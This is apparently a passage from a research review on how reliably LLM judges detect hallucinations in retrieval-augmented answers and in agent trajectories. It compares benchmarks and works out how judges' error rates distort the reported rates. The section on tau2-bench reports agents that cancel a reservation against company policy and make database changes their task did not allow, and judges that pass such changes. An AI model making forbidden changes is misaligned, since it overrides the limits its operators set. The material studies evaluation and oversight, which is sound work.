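| Summarization | 13 of 30 | 35 |
| Question answering | 28 of 30 | 76 |
| Business descriptions | 30 of 30 | 109 |

Most of the flagged spans were real hallucinations, but the judge's mistakes were more often false alarms than misses. It left faithful summaries alone and rarely flagged supported text in the others, but false alarms were much more common in the other two tasks. In one answer about a fish recipe, it flagged the cooking spray, the cheese and the vegetable slices, all of which the source passage mentions. In a business description, it flagged the location as unsupported because the address field was empty, although another field named the city.

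This comparison is a useful test of transfer because it used the same judge and three models for each task and changed the prompt only to suit the task. The judge's errors on summaries did not reliably predict its errors on questions. The sample was small, at 30 answers per task, and a newer judge might be more consistent, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if the errors transferred strictly.

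Judges may wrongly flag answers to questions because these answers tend to be long lists of separate claims. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, independently of each other, will flag about 10% of faithful answers with five claims and 33% of those with 20. Summaries are short by design, so the judge has fewer chances to make this mistake.

In this check, Bar-Shalom and colleagues probably found false alarms more easily than misses, because they could see what the judge had flagged but had to find any misses themselves. The check is therefore good evidence that the judge flags supported text in question answering, but weaker evidence that it rarely misses anything.

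Showing a judge other annotated outputs based on the same source might reduce both kinds of error. Tamber and colleagues did this with summaries, and their method, FaithJudge, also covers RAGTruth's questions and business descriptions. For those tasks, the examples come from RAGTruth's annotations, so the judge could learn to overlook the errors the annotators missed.

FaithJudge's results on summaries also suggest a problem with true additions. Its best judge flagged 13% of the summaries that annotators considered consistent, but 40% (34 of 84) of summaries whose only fault was true background information absent from the article. Additions that may be true make up a much larger share of marked spans in question answering than in summaries. Whether a judge should flag such additions, and how reliably it does, will therefore affect its reported rate more in RAG than in summarization.

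### Do judges get worse on long documents?

The three passages that accompany a question in RAGTruth average only 243 words in total, while deployed systems may retrieve dozens of pages. TRIVIA+ includes much longer sources, and every detector that Chen and colleagues tested on it scored worse on the longest ones. The plain judge's F1 was 0.71 on sources under 1,000 characters, 0.72 on those between 1,000 and 5,000, and 0.62 on longer ones.

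For the plain judge, this fall may have little to do with length. F1 depends on prevalence as well as on a judge's error rates. In the notation used earlier,

F1 = 2πr / (π + πr + (1 − π)f).

The prevalence of hallucinations in TRIVIA+ falls from 40% on the shortest sources to 28% on the longest. If the plain judge kept its overall recall of 82% and its false-alarm rate of about 29% at every length, this change alone would lower its F1 from 0.73 to 0.64. Its observed F1 fell by the same amount, from 0.71 to 0.62, so prevalence could explain the drop. The small trained model's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50, much more than the change in prevalence can explain, so length or something related to it seems to hurt that detector.

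The labels on long sources are also the least trustworthy. Prevalence may be lower there because annotators let a claim pass when they couldn't find it in the source, the opposite of what the crowd workers did with the hotel descriptions. But differences in length and difficulty between the question sets could also explain it.

Dividing a long source into pieces, as RT4CHART does, creates a different problem when the pieces are too short, because the evidence for a claim is more likely to be split between them. RT4CHART's precision on RAGTruth-Enhance was between 64% and 68% with 15-sentence pieces, compared with about 77% with 25-sentence pieces. A RAG judge that is given only a few short extracts may therefore report claims as hallucinations when the full documents support them.

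### Hallucinations written to order

Planting errors deliberately is one way to avoid relying on annotators to find them. For HaluEval's question-answering set, researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to write incorrect answers, so the labels come from the instructions. Chen and colleagues point out that these labels can still be wrong, because the model may fail to produce an error when told to, and an answer labeled correct may contain an accidental error.

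Planted errors can also be too easy to recognize. The small trained model scored an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.67 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, where the hallucinations arose naturally. It had evidently learned to recognize the style of the planted answers, which doesn't help it detect natural hallucinations.

The plain judge's F1 also fell, from 0.83 on HaluEval to 0.62 on RAGTruth, again mainly because hallucinations are less common in RAGTruth. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with about 18% of the answers in RAGTruth's question-answering test set. If the judge had kept its HaluEval recall and false-alarm rate, it would have scored about 0.59 on RAGTruth, slightly below its actual score. Planted errors therefore seem to mislead mainly when developers train a detector on them. For a prompted judge, recall and false-alarm rates are more informative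 than a comparison of F1 scores.

### When the search step fails

A RAG answer can be faithful to the retrieved text and still be false. Suppose a company has stopped including priority support in one of its plans, but the search step retrieves last year's policy. A model that reports that policy correctly will tell the customer, falsely, that the plan includes priority support. A judge that compares the answer with the retrieved policy will pass it, and by the standard of faithfulness it should. Under TRIVIA+'s instructions, annotators label a claim as supported if the article supports it, even when the claim is clearly wrong.

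Conversely, if the search step misses the relevant page and the model answers correctly from memory, the answer is true but unsupported. Yu and colleagues acknowledge both problems as limits of RT4CHART, which treats the retrieved text as the only evidence. RAGTruth's prompt for questions requires the model to say it can't answer when the passages lack the information, so answering from memory also violates the prompt, though a user who wants a correct answer may not mind.

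These errors can nearly cancel out in the totals. For example, a model might give 1,000 answers, 100 of them based on outdated documents that would make a faithful answer false. Whether or not the documents are outdated, the model departs from them in 20% of its answers, and 30% of those departures contain only true additions. A perfect judge of faithfulness would flag 200 answers, of which 140 are false and 60 are true. Another 80 answers are false because the model faithfully repeated an outdated document, so 220 answers are false in total. The reported rate of 20% is close to the 22% of answers that are false, even though the judge flagged 60 true answers and passed 80 false ones.

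Better faithfulness labels would not reveal those 80 errors. RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ give the model a fixed set of documents, and their annotators judge the answer against those documents. Their hallucination rates therefore leave out false answers caused by a bad search. To count them, someone has to check the retrieved documents against an independent source or compare the final answers with what is true.

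## Can LLM judges find hallucinations in the work of agents?

LLM judges find many of the hallucinations in agents' work, but none of those tested so far is reliable. Some judges miss most failures, others flag most correct work, and changing the prompt can turn the first kind into the second. A search of the literature found no study that directly tests whether human annotators overlook hallucinations in agents' trajectories, as they did in news summaries.

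### What a judge has to check

A judge can check a summary against a single source, the article, but the steps of an agent's trajectory have to be checked against different sources. The judge must compare the agent's plan with the user's instructions and with what the agent knew at that point. It must compare each tool call with the request and with the tool's definition, which lists the inputs the tool accepts. It must also compare the agent's reading of each tool result with the result itself, and the final report with everything that happened, including whether each action succeeded.

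Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a dental appointment to Thursday afternoon.

- In a planning hallucination, the agent plans around the clinic closing at three on Thursdays, though neither the user nor any tool has told it so.
- In a tool-use hallucination, it searches for free slots with a patient number that it made up.
- In a result-reading hallucination, the search returns free slots at 2:00 and 4:30, and the agent tells the user that 3:30 is free.

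A judge also has to distinguish claims an agent makes from claims it only reports. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that failed to do this in a multi-agent system, where one agent may mention another's error without endorsing it.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares LLM judges of coding agents with the majority verdicts of three human annotators on 200 instances. The judges agreed closely with the annotators on narrow checks, such as those on file reading, but did worse on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

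### Finding the step where the error began

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can find the step at which a hallucination first enters an agent's trajectory. This root step is the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. The dataset contains 693 human-labeled trajectories from seven agent systems, averaging 7.6 steps. A trajectory counts as hallucinated if its final answer differs from the stored correct answer, and 443 of them meet this criterion.

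This definition counts an agent as hallucinating if it accurately repeats a false web page, but not if it invents a fact and still reaches the right answer. Some of the questions come from SimpleQA, so a mistake in its answer key could also cause a correct trajectory to be labeled as hallucinated.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the standard prompt, naming the root step in 41.1% of the hallucinated trajectories, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. On tool-use hallucinations, the five commercial models averaged only 11.6%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the best of the five at 19.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.6%.

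Random guessing may be too weak a baseline, because root steps can cluster at particular positions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies this clustering as the main confound in such tests and reports scores as the gain over guessing from position alone.

The scores are also low partly because Liu, Yang and colleagues removed most of the easy cases. They ran four language models on each trajectory and discarded the trajectories on which all four agreed. They report that three models' F1 was about 18 points lower on AgentHallu than on three sets of single responses, including HaluEval and RAGTruth. But they filtered only the trajectories this way, so the gap doesn't show that trajectories are harder to judge.

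Ambiguous labels are a less likely explanation for the poor results on tool use, because before discussion annotators agreed on the root step more often on tool tasks (85.4%) than overall (77.9%). However, the annotators had the correct answer, model-written solutions and root steps suggested by language models, all of which the judges lacked. The tool-use category also includes calls that the agent should have made but didn't. A missing call leaves nothing in the trajectory for a judge to identify, and it may not count as a hallucination under the definition used here.

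The published scores also imply how often each judge flagged a trajectory. The labels put a hallucination in 64% of them.

| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Share flagged | Root step named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 17% | 47% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 61% | 26% | 48% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 52% | 70% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 43% | 63% | 36.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 72% | 45% | 62% | 33.4% |

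On the same trajectories, GPT-5 would underestimate the hallucination rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro would overestimate it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash would come close to the right rate, but only because their many false alarms roughly offset their misses. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 70.6%, but flagging every trajectory would have scored 64%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads in naming the root step, apparently because it flags more trajectories. Assuming a judge names no step in a trajectory it doesn't flag, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each named the right step in about half of the hallucinated trajectories they flagged.

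Longer trajectories were harder to judge. GPT-5 identified the root step in 40.3% of hallucinated trajectories with at most five steps, but in 23.9% of those with 11 or more. Showing it the trajectory one step at a time and asking for a verdict after each step raised its overall score from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This used more than three times as many tokens and did not improve its verdicts on whether a trajectory contained a hallucination.

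### Are trajectories harder to judge than text?

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* by testing the same 14 models as judges of both text and agent trajectories. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, is in English and Chinese. They planted factual errors in Wikipedia passages and in answers to questions. In each trajectory they chose for an error, they planted a planning, tool-use or result-reading mistake in one turn of a real trajectory, then adjusted the later turns to fit. Half of the test items had no planted error. Judges could answer "uncertain", which earned half a point.

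Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best accuracy on text, about 85% in English and 84% in Chinese. On trajectories, GPT-5.4 was best in English, at 72.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was best in Chinese, at 64.6%. Qiu and colleagues conclude that trajectories are harder.

In English, their own results support this only for some models. At least eight of the 14 scored higher on trajectories than on text. Part of the reason is that several models often answered "uncertain" about text but almost never about trajectories. The middle column below leaves those answers out:

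| Judge (English) | Text | Text, without "uncertain" answers | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 92% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 74% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 75% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 84% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 66% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.1% | 60% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 54% | 66.6% |

GPT-5 Mini was uncertain about more than half of the texts. It judged 84% of the rest correctly, well above its score on trajectories, although the texts it declined to judge were probably the hardest. Five of the eight models still did better on trajectories when uncertain answers were excluded, all of them open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families.

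Those models may have learned fewer facts. HaluCheck's judges received no source with the text. One passage links a Samsung television service to the webOS operating system, and a judge that hasn't learned that webOS belongs to LG has nothing to check this against. A trajectory, by contrast, contains most of the evidence. HaluCheck therefore compares checking facts from memory with checking claims against a record. Neither task is much like judging a summary against its article, so the results can't show how much accuracy a judge loses between summaries and agents' work.

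Qiu and colleagues also tested the judges on descriptions of invented people, places and things. GPT-5 Mini scored 96.7% in English and Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.4%, but the gap comes from the scoring, which gave half a point for answering "uncertain". GPT-5 Mini called nearly all the descriptions hallucinated, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" to 93% of them. Judging from the figures, neither model passed any description as factual, so a user who checks everything that a judge doesn't clearly pass would have caught them all with either model.

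In Chinese, 13 of the 14 models scored higher on text than on trajectories, but the trajectory results are strange. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 45% and 55% on trajectories, about what guessing would give, and GPT-5.4 fell from 72.4% in English to 50.5%. Invalid planted errors explain little of this. A manual check found that 84% of the planted errors were valid in Chinese and 92% in English, and the invalid ones could lower a perfect judge's score by only about eight points.

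False alarms probably explain more. On average, the judges caught about 80% of planted trajectory errors. They also wrongly flagged about 60% of the clean trajectories if that 80% covers both languages, or about 44% if it covers only English. At HaluCheck's prevalence of 50%, the average judge would therefore report too many hallucinations.

Some of those false alarms could be real errors, because Qiu and colleagues treated the original trajectories as free of hallucinations. They manually verified known labels but did not search each trajectory from scratch. Reviewers could check for missed errors by reading a sample of the original trajectories that several judges flagged.

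Planted errors may also differ from those that agents make on their own, as in the RAG benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues also ran the 14 models on AgentHallu. Accuracy on the two sets of trajectories was barely correlated (0.17), whereas the equivalent figure for English text was 0.95. Recall correlated strongly (0.87), but that may only be because judges that flag more trajectories in one set also flag more in the other. Training two Qwen models on HaluCheck's examples made them worse at judging AgentHallu's trajectories.

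### New code and the meaning of "supported"

A judge that looks for unsupported text has trouble with coding agents, because they are supposed to write things that their sources don't contain. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) started from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with their accepted fixes. They presented each fix as a coding assistant's answer and planted small errors in half of them, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. The judge saw the request, the relevant code and the answer, and had to mark the exact hallucinated text.

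Two large open-weight models, prompted but not trained for the task, reached a span F1 of at most 0.22. With the prompt written for code, Nemotron 3 Ultra had a recall of 0.59 and a precision of 0.13, so it marked about 4.5 times as much text as was hallucinated. In most cases the judges flagged correct new code as unsupported instead of checking whether it followed from the request and the existing code.

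The judges also did poorly on yes-or-no verdicts. When an answer counted as flagged if the judge marked anything in it, Nemotron's F1 was 0.70, compared with 0.67 for flagging every answer.

The same weakness did not appear on documents. With one general prompt, gpt-oss-120b had a span F1 between 0.60 and 0.67 on answers about research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia articles, but only 0.33 on answers about tool output and 0.18 on code. This is better evidence than HaluCheck's of how much worse a judge performs outside ordinary text, because the judge had a source in every case and all the errors were planted by similar methods.

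A much smaller model that Kovács and colleagues trained on such examples reached 0.60 on code. Its training and test sets used different code repositories but the same method of planting errors, so it may have learned to recognize the method. Kovács and colleagues also gave the judges only finished answers, not trajectories, and those answers were edited human fixes rather than the natural output of an agent.

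### When an agent breaks the rules

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied complete trajectories with natural errors. The agents came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can change the company's database. In one episode, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation. The agent cancels it even though the airline's policy doesn't allow this, and the conversation ends politely.

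Im ran 2,160 such episodes. The benchmark scores each episode by comparing the final database and the required actions with a stored solution. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, saw the conversation and tool calls but not that solution. Its two verdicts on the same episode matched 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, so it reported a failure rate of about 4%, compared with the benchmark's 47%.

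To see which was right, Im and a colleague labeled 120 episodes without seeing the stored solutions or any automatic verdict. They weighted the results to represent the whole set, which gave a true failure rate of about 43%. In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent had made a database change that the task did not allow. The table shows how several judges performed when given the full conversation. The middle columns are shares of all episodes.

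| Judge | Failures passed | Correct episodes failed | Failure rate it would report | Forbidden changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38.5% | 1.1% | 6% | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.1% | 5.3% | 15% | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 13.2% | 43% | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the company's policy | 0% | 42.0% | 85% | 0 of 11 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 7.0% | 11.2% | 47% | 0 of 11 |

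GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest judge, misjudged one episode in four, yet its verdicts would give almost exactly the right failure rate. With the policy document added to its prompt, it caught every forbidden change but also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered entirely correct. The same document made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini, which passed all 11 forbidden changes.

A simple rule caught all 11 without using a language model. It fails an episode if the database changed when the task called for no change, or stayed the same when the task called for one. The rule was bound to catch these cases because they are defined as episodes with an unexpected change, and it works only if someone has specified in advance whether each task calls for a change. It found only 24 of the 53 episodes in which the annotators disagreed with the agent's decision to change the database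 or leave it alone. In most of the episodes it missed, the agent made the expected change but with the wrong content or timing. Still, a company that can specify which requests should lead to a change could add the rule to a judge at little cost.

The study measures task errors, which include more than hallucinations. The agent hallucinated if it cancelled the reservation because it made up a refundable fare, but if it read the fare correctly and ignored the policy, it only broke a rule. Im's labels don't separate these cases, so a judge that passed these failures did not necessarily miss a hallucination.

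Im also used GPT-4.1 mini to approve database changes before they happened, and it made the opposite mistake. In one episode, it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing in the conversation confirmed the order was still pending. The shop's system had confirmed this at character 950 of a tool result, but the judge's input included only the first 800 characters of each message. Missing evidence can cause false alarms here, as it can with short extracts in RAG.

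### Have annotators missed hallucinations in trajectories?

Atasoy and colleagues suggest that human labels understate hallucination, but this remains untested for agents. The judges' mistakes described so far don't show whether the human labels are complete. To test that, people would have to review trajectories that annotators had already labeled, including some that nobody disputed, and count the hallucinations that the first annotators overlooked.

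Audits of other kinds of agent labels more often found labels that overstated errors. In Im's sample of 120 episodes, the benchmark's automatic scoring marked more correct episodes as failures than incorrect episodes as successes, though the sample is small enough that the difference could be due to chance. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) reports that in 12 of 100 failed runs on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, the agent had not caused the failure. Kovács and colleagues reviewed all 2,038 of their code test answers and reclassified five from hallucinated to clean. None of these audits tests how well people find hallucinations, because the labels came from automatic scoring or from deliberately planted errors.

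Some human labels are incomplete by design. Who&When, a widely used set of failed runs by teams of agents, marks a single decisive mistake in each run. As *CatchBench* (2026) points out, a run may contain other bad steps. A judge that correctly flags one of them gets no credit, so its measured accuracy may be too low. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents new annotations of 88 of these runs, but a language model wrote them, so they can't serve as an independent check on the human labels.

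TRAIL is more useful here because its annotators marked every error they found, 841 in 148 trajectories. Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025) report in *AgentCompass* that their detector found valid errors that these annotators had missed. This is the closest result to Atasoy and colleagues' finding, but Kartik and colleagues give examples without a count, and they work for the company that makes the detector.

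Other results on TRAIL suggest that missing labels are not the main reason judges score badly there. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of steps flagged by a judge where annotators had also marked an error. When GPT-5.4 read each trajectory in one go, the share was 29% on research tasks and 7% on coding tasks. Annotators marked an error in about 29% of all TRAIL's steps, so flagging steps at random would also score about 29% on the whole set. When the same model judged each step separately, within a system that also assessed the whole run, the shares rose to 82% and 86%. Such close agreement would be unlikely if annotators had overlooked most of the real errors. Madvil and colleagues also work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and their measure doesn't show how many errors the system missed.

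*Counsel* (2026) comes close to the necessary review. Its annotators checked whether the errors that three LLM judges reported in agents' trajectories were real. But they read only trajectories in which a judge had flagged something, and they assessed the judges' comments instead of earlier human labels. The result can show how many of the judges' flags are right, but not how many errors people or judges miss.

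A review would also need a precise definition, because people often disagree about trajectories. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators initially scored 0.64 for agreement on which step was decisive, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two annotators working blind mostly agreed on which value an agent had carried forward after a faulty tool call. But they agreed in only 24 of 42 cases on whether this counted as quietly replacing the faulty value, partly because they differed over whether repeating the identical call counted.

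Using models to help with labeling could also hide missed errors. Annotators of AgentHallu and the benchmark in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) started from steps that language models had proposed. If they tended to accept those proposals, the labels will make judges built on similar models look more accurate than they are, the opposite of what Atasoy and colleagues found in summarization.

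## What happens to the measured rate when an error spreads across steps?

Small error rates add up over a long trajectory, so an agent that rarely hallucinates at any one step can still hallucinate in a third of its trajectories. When later steps build on an error, the measured rate also depends on what one counts. A judge that compares each step only with the steps before it can find where the error began, but will accept later steps that follow from it. In one experiment with a short chain of agents, errors seemed to become harder to detect, but in another, later agents corrected many of them.

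### If the steps were independent

Suppose that every step has the same probability p of containing a hallucination, whatever happened at the other steps. A trajectory of n steps then has no hallucination with probability (1 − p)^n, so

share of trajectories with a hallucination = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 2% and n = 20, this is 33%.

Now let a judge check each step separately and flag the trajectory if it flags any step. As with single outputs, it flags a step with probability q = pr + (1 − p)f, where r is its recall and f its false-alarm rate. It therefore flags 1 − (1 − q)^n of the trajectories. For p = 2% and r = 0.7, this gives:

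| Steps | Trajectories with a hallucination | Flagged, no false alarms | Flagged, 1% false alarms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 7% | 11% |
| 20 | 33% | 25% | 38% |
| 50 | 64% | 51% | 70% |
| 100 | 87% | 76% | 91% |

The reported rate is correct when q = p, which means that false alarms and misses are equally common at each step: (1 − p)f = p(1 − r). Solving for f gives

f = p(1 − r)/(1 − p),

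or about 0.6% here. The number of steps drops out, so a judge that is balanced on short trajectories stays balanced on long ones. But 0.6% is a demanding standard, since it allows one false alarm in about 160 clean steps. Even a judge that meets it will flag 12% of the clean 20-step trajectories and miss some of the hallucinated ones.

Real tasks also differ in difficulty. If an agent never hallucinates on half of its tasks and hallucinates in 4% of steps on the other half, its average is still 2% per step, but only 28% of its 20-step trajectories contain a hallucination. Applying the formula to an average step rate therefore overstates the share of trajectories affected.

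### When later steps build on the error

Suppose an organizer asks an agent whether a conference lunch fits a $4,000 budget. Lunch costs $25 a person and the sign-up sheet lists 140 people, so the true cost is $3,500.

1. The agent reads the sheet and notes that 180 people have signed up.
2. It multiplies 180 by $25 and gets $4,500.
3. It compares this with the budget and concludes that the lunch is $500 too expensive.
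4. It advises the organizer to choose a cheaper menu.

Only the first step misreads its evidence. The multiplication in step 2 and the comparison in step 3 are correct, and the advice in step 4 follows from them, so a judge that compares each step only with the previous one will pass all three. A judge that also has the sign-up sheet can catch the error in step 1 by comparing two numbers. To reject step 4, it has to work back through the budget, the price and the attendance, because the advice doesn't include the false figure.

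Errors that spread like this can affect far more steps than they start in. In the extreme case, the agent never corrects an error and every later step depends on it. Step i is then wrong if an error entered at any of the first i steps, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^i. With p = 2%, an average of 19% of the first 20 steps are wrong, although errors enter at only 2% of them.

### Four ways to count the same errors

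In a hypothetical set of 100 four-step trajectories, the agent makes one error at the first step in 20 of them. In 15 of those 20, it never notices the error and ends with a wrong result. In the other five, it rereads the source at step 3 and corrects itself, so only the first two steps are wrong.

| What one counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Root steps | 20 of 400 | 5% |
| All affected steps | 70 of 400 | 17.5% |
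| Affected trajectories | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Wrong final results | 15 of 100 | 15% |

A judge that perfectly compares each step with its context would report an error rate of 5%. This matches the rate of root steps but is less than a third of the rate of affected steps.

Benchmarks differ in which wrong steps they count, and most count errors of every kind, not only hallucinations. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories for *AgentProcessBench*. Once an agent makes an error, their rule marks every dependent step as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) uses the same rule. In *AgentProcessBench*, 32% to 65% of steps in unsuccessful trajectories were wrong, depending on the task set, compared with 4% to 14% in successful ones.

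This rule can overrate an agent that gives up early. A small Qwen model had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often stopped before its mistakes could affect many later steps. An agent that makes the same error but continues for 20 more steps scores far lower, even if it makes no new errors.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, divided 2,790 research-agent trajectories into segments, such as a search or a check of a source. They counted every segment that introduced, relied on or repeated a harmful error, but left out mistakes the agent recovered from. By this rule, 68% of all trajectories contained an error, as did 37% of those that ended with the right answer. The published shares imply that about 51% ended with a wrong answer. Errors affected 17% of the segments in failed trajectories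 and 6% in successful ones. Someone could report any of these figures as the agents' error rate, though they all describe the same trajectories.

Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, also measured how often an agent recovers from its errors. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on two sets of tool-use tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra then identified the wrong steps and judged whether the agent later corrected them.

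| | BFCL-v3 | tau2-bench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories with an error | 79% | 96% | 84% |
| Steps with an error | 16% | 29% | 19% |
| Wrong steps later put right | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Affected trajectories with every error put right | 18% | 3% | 14% |

The agent corrected a similar share of wrong steps in both sets, but it rarely corrected every error in a tau2-bench trajectory. One likely reason is that those trajectories contained more errors, all of which had to be corrected. Across both sets, about 72% of trajectories had at least one error that the agent never corrected.

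A narrow definition of error propagation can make it look rare. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined the trajectories of six research agents on 100 queries chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations. It defines "propagation hallucination" as a planned action that looks reasonable but rests on an earlier hallucinated claim. Such cases made up 0.2% to 1.8% of actions in the five agents whose plans were visible. Yet across all six agents, 22% to 32% of claims were fabricated or attributed to the wrong source. The propagation rate covers only actions, so it leaves out false claims that follow from other false claims.

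Zhan and colleagues also traced chains of errors back to their origins. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the trajectory. An early error has more later steps to affect, so this doesn't necessarily mean that early steps are more error-prone. If errors were spread evenly, and the chance that one led to another were proportional to the number of steps remaining, about 56% of those that led to others would fall in the first third.

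### Do errors become harder to detect?

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a chain of four agents, all running on GPT-4o mini. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into a short report, and a Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent after the Researcher sees only the previous agent's output.

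The chain worked on 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of financial questions with known answers. After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in total. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. A GPT-4o judge then looked for suspicious claims in each agent's output without seeing the filings. A separate program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

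| Output examined | Found by GPT-4o judge | Found by number-matching program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that each transformation hides the error further. In their example, an inflated figure for Boeing's costs becomes a percentage increase, then a sentence about supply chain trouble. The Reviewer approves the sentence because nothing in the report contradicts it. The judge's measured rate fell most, by 11.6 points, when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations.

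However, the percentages are shares of all 346 planted errors, and neither detector can find a wrong figure that a later agent left out. A second experiment, with the same planted errors but with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, suggests this happened often. Without any checks, 97% of the altered figures appeared in the Researcher's output, 92% in the Analyst's and 66% in the Writer's, and 61% survived to the end.

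If the first chain lost figures at the same rate, the judge found about 74% of the figures present at the start, 66% of those remaining after the Analyst and 84% of those remaining at the end. These estimates are rough because the two chains used different models and an error can survive in a ratio or a conclusion after the figure is gone. Still, the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% probably occurred partly because some errors became harder to recognize and partly because others disappeared.

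The judge's task was also unusually hard because, without the filings, it could only consider whether a figure looked plausible. Four other models that checked the Researcher's output in the same way found between 51% and 87% of the errors, and all four did better on percentages than on dollar amounts. An error is easier to spot in a percentage, which can look absurd when wrong, than in a large company's costs, which could plausibly be 15% higher. The study also gives no false-alarm rate for the judge, so we can't tell from its results whether the judge would report too many errors or too few.

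In the second experiment, Singh and Pawar also had a program check the figures against the correct ones after each of the first three agents and pass on any corrections. With these checks, 16.2% of the planted errors survived, compared with 58.4% when the program checked only the final report. This comparison favors the early checks because no agent remained to act on what the final check found.

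The early checks individually caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. Together they would have caught 89% if their misses had been independent, but they caught 76.9%, barely more than the first check alone. A judge that examines every step may also get several chances to catch a spreading error, but the extra chances can add little if it misses the same errors each time.

### Do later agents correct errors?

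In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that hallucination decreased along a chain of models. They ran 250 chains of two models and 250 of three on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote a new version, for a total of 1,250 texts.

An automatic score from 0 to 1 measured hallucination. The scoring procedure splits a text into claims, measures how closely each resembles a set of reference facts, and combines the result with an LLM judge's assessment. A separate measure, factual accuracy, compares the claims with verified facts.

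| Chain | Hallucination score, first to last | Factual accuracy, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | 0.413 → 0.345 | 0.795 → 0.790 |
| Three models | 0.422 → 0.272 | 0.789 → 0.769 |

The improvement may partly reflect which model wrote last. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these chains, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. For example, the average for all of Llama's texts equals the average for the third texts. A model that scores well in any position would therefore, when writing last, make the chain appear to correct itself.

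Another test varied the order of the models. Chains that ended with Llama finished at 0.263 or 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 or 0.338. GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 when it wrote first, so it did better when it had earlier answers to work from. Rewriting seems to help, but by less than the three-model chains suggest.

Jamshidi and colleagues also matched each claim with its nearest equivalent in the next text. These are the average results for each handoff:

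| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Hallucination preserved | 21.3% |
| Hallucination weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Hallucination amplified | 7.3% |
| True claim distorted or removed | 3.8% |
| Transformed | 1.6% |

A weakened claim is closer to the facts but may still be wrong. Deletion lowers the hallucination score without adding anything true, and some changes damaged correct claims. This may explain why factual accuracy fell along with the hallucination score. The score is also an average over claims, so it can fall when a later model adds true statements, even if every false one remains.

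The results of the two experiments are compatible because the later agents had very different information. Models are trained on a lot of text about photosynthesis and can correct a mistake from memory, but an agent that sees only an altered figure for a company's costs has little evidence that it is wrong. Errors can therefore shrink when later steps have an independent way to check them, and persist when the only evidence is what an earlier step wrote.

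### Short chains and working agents

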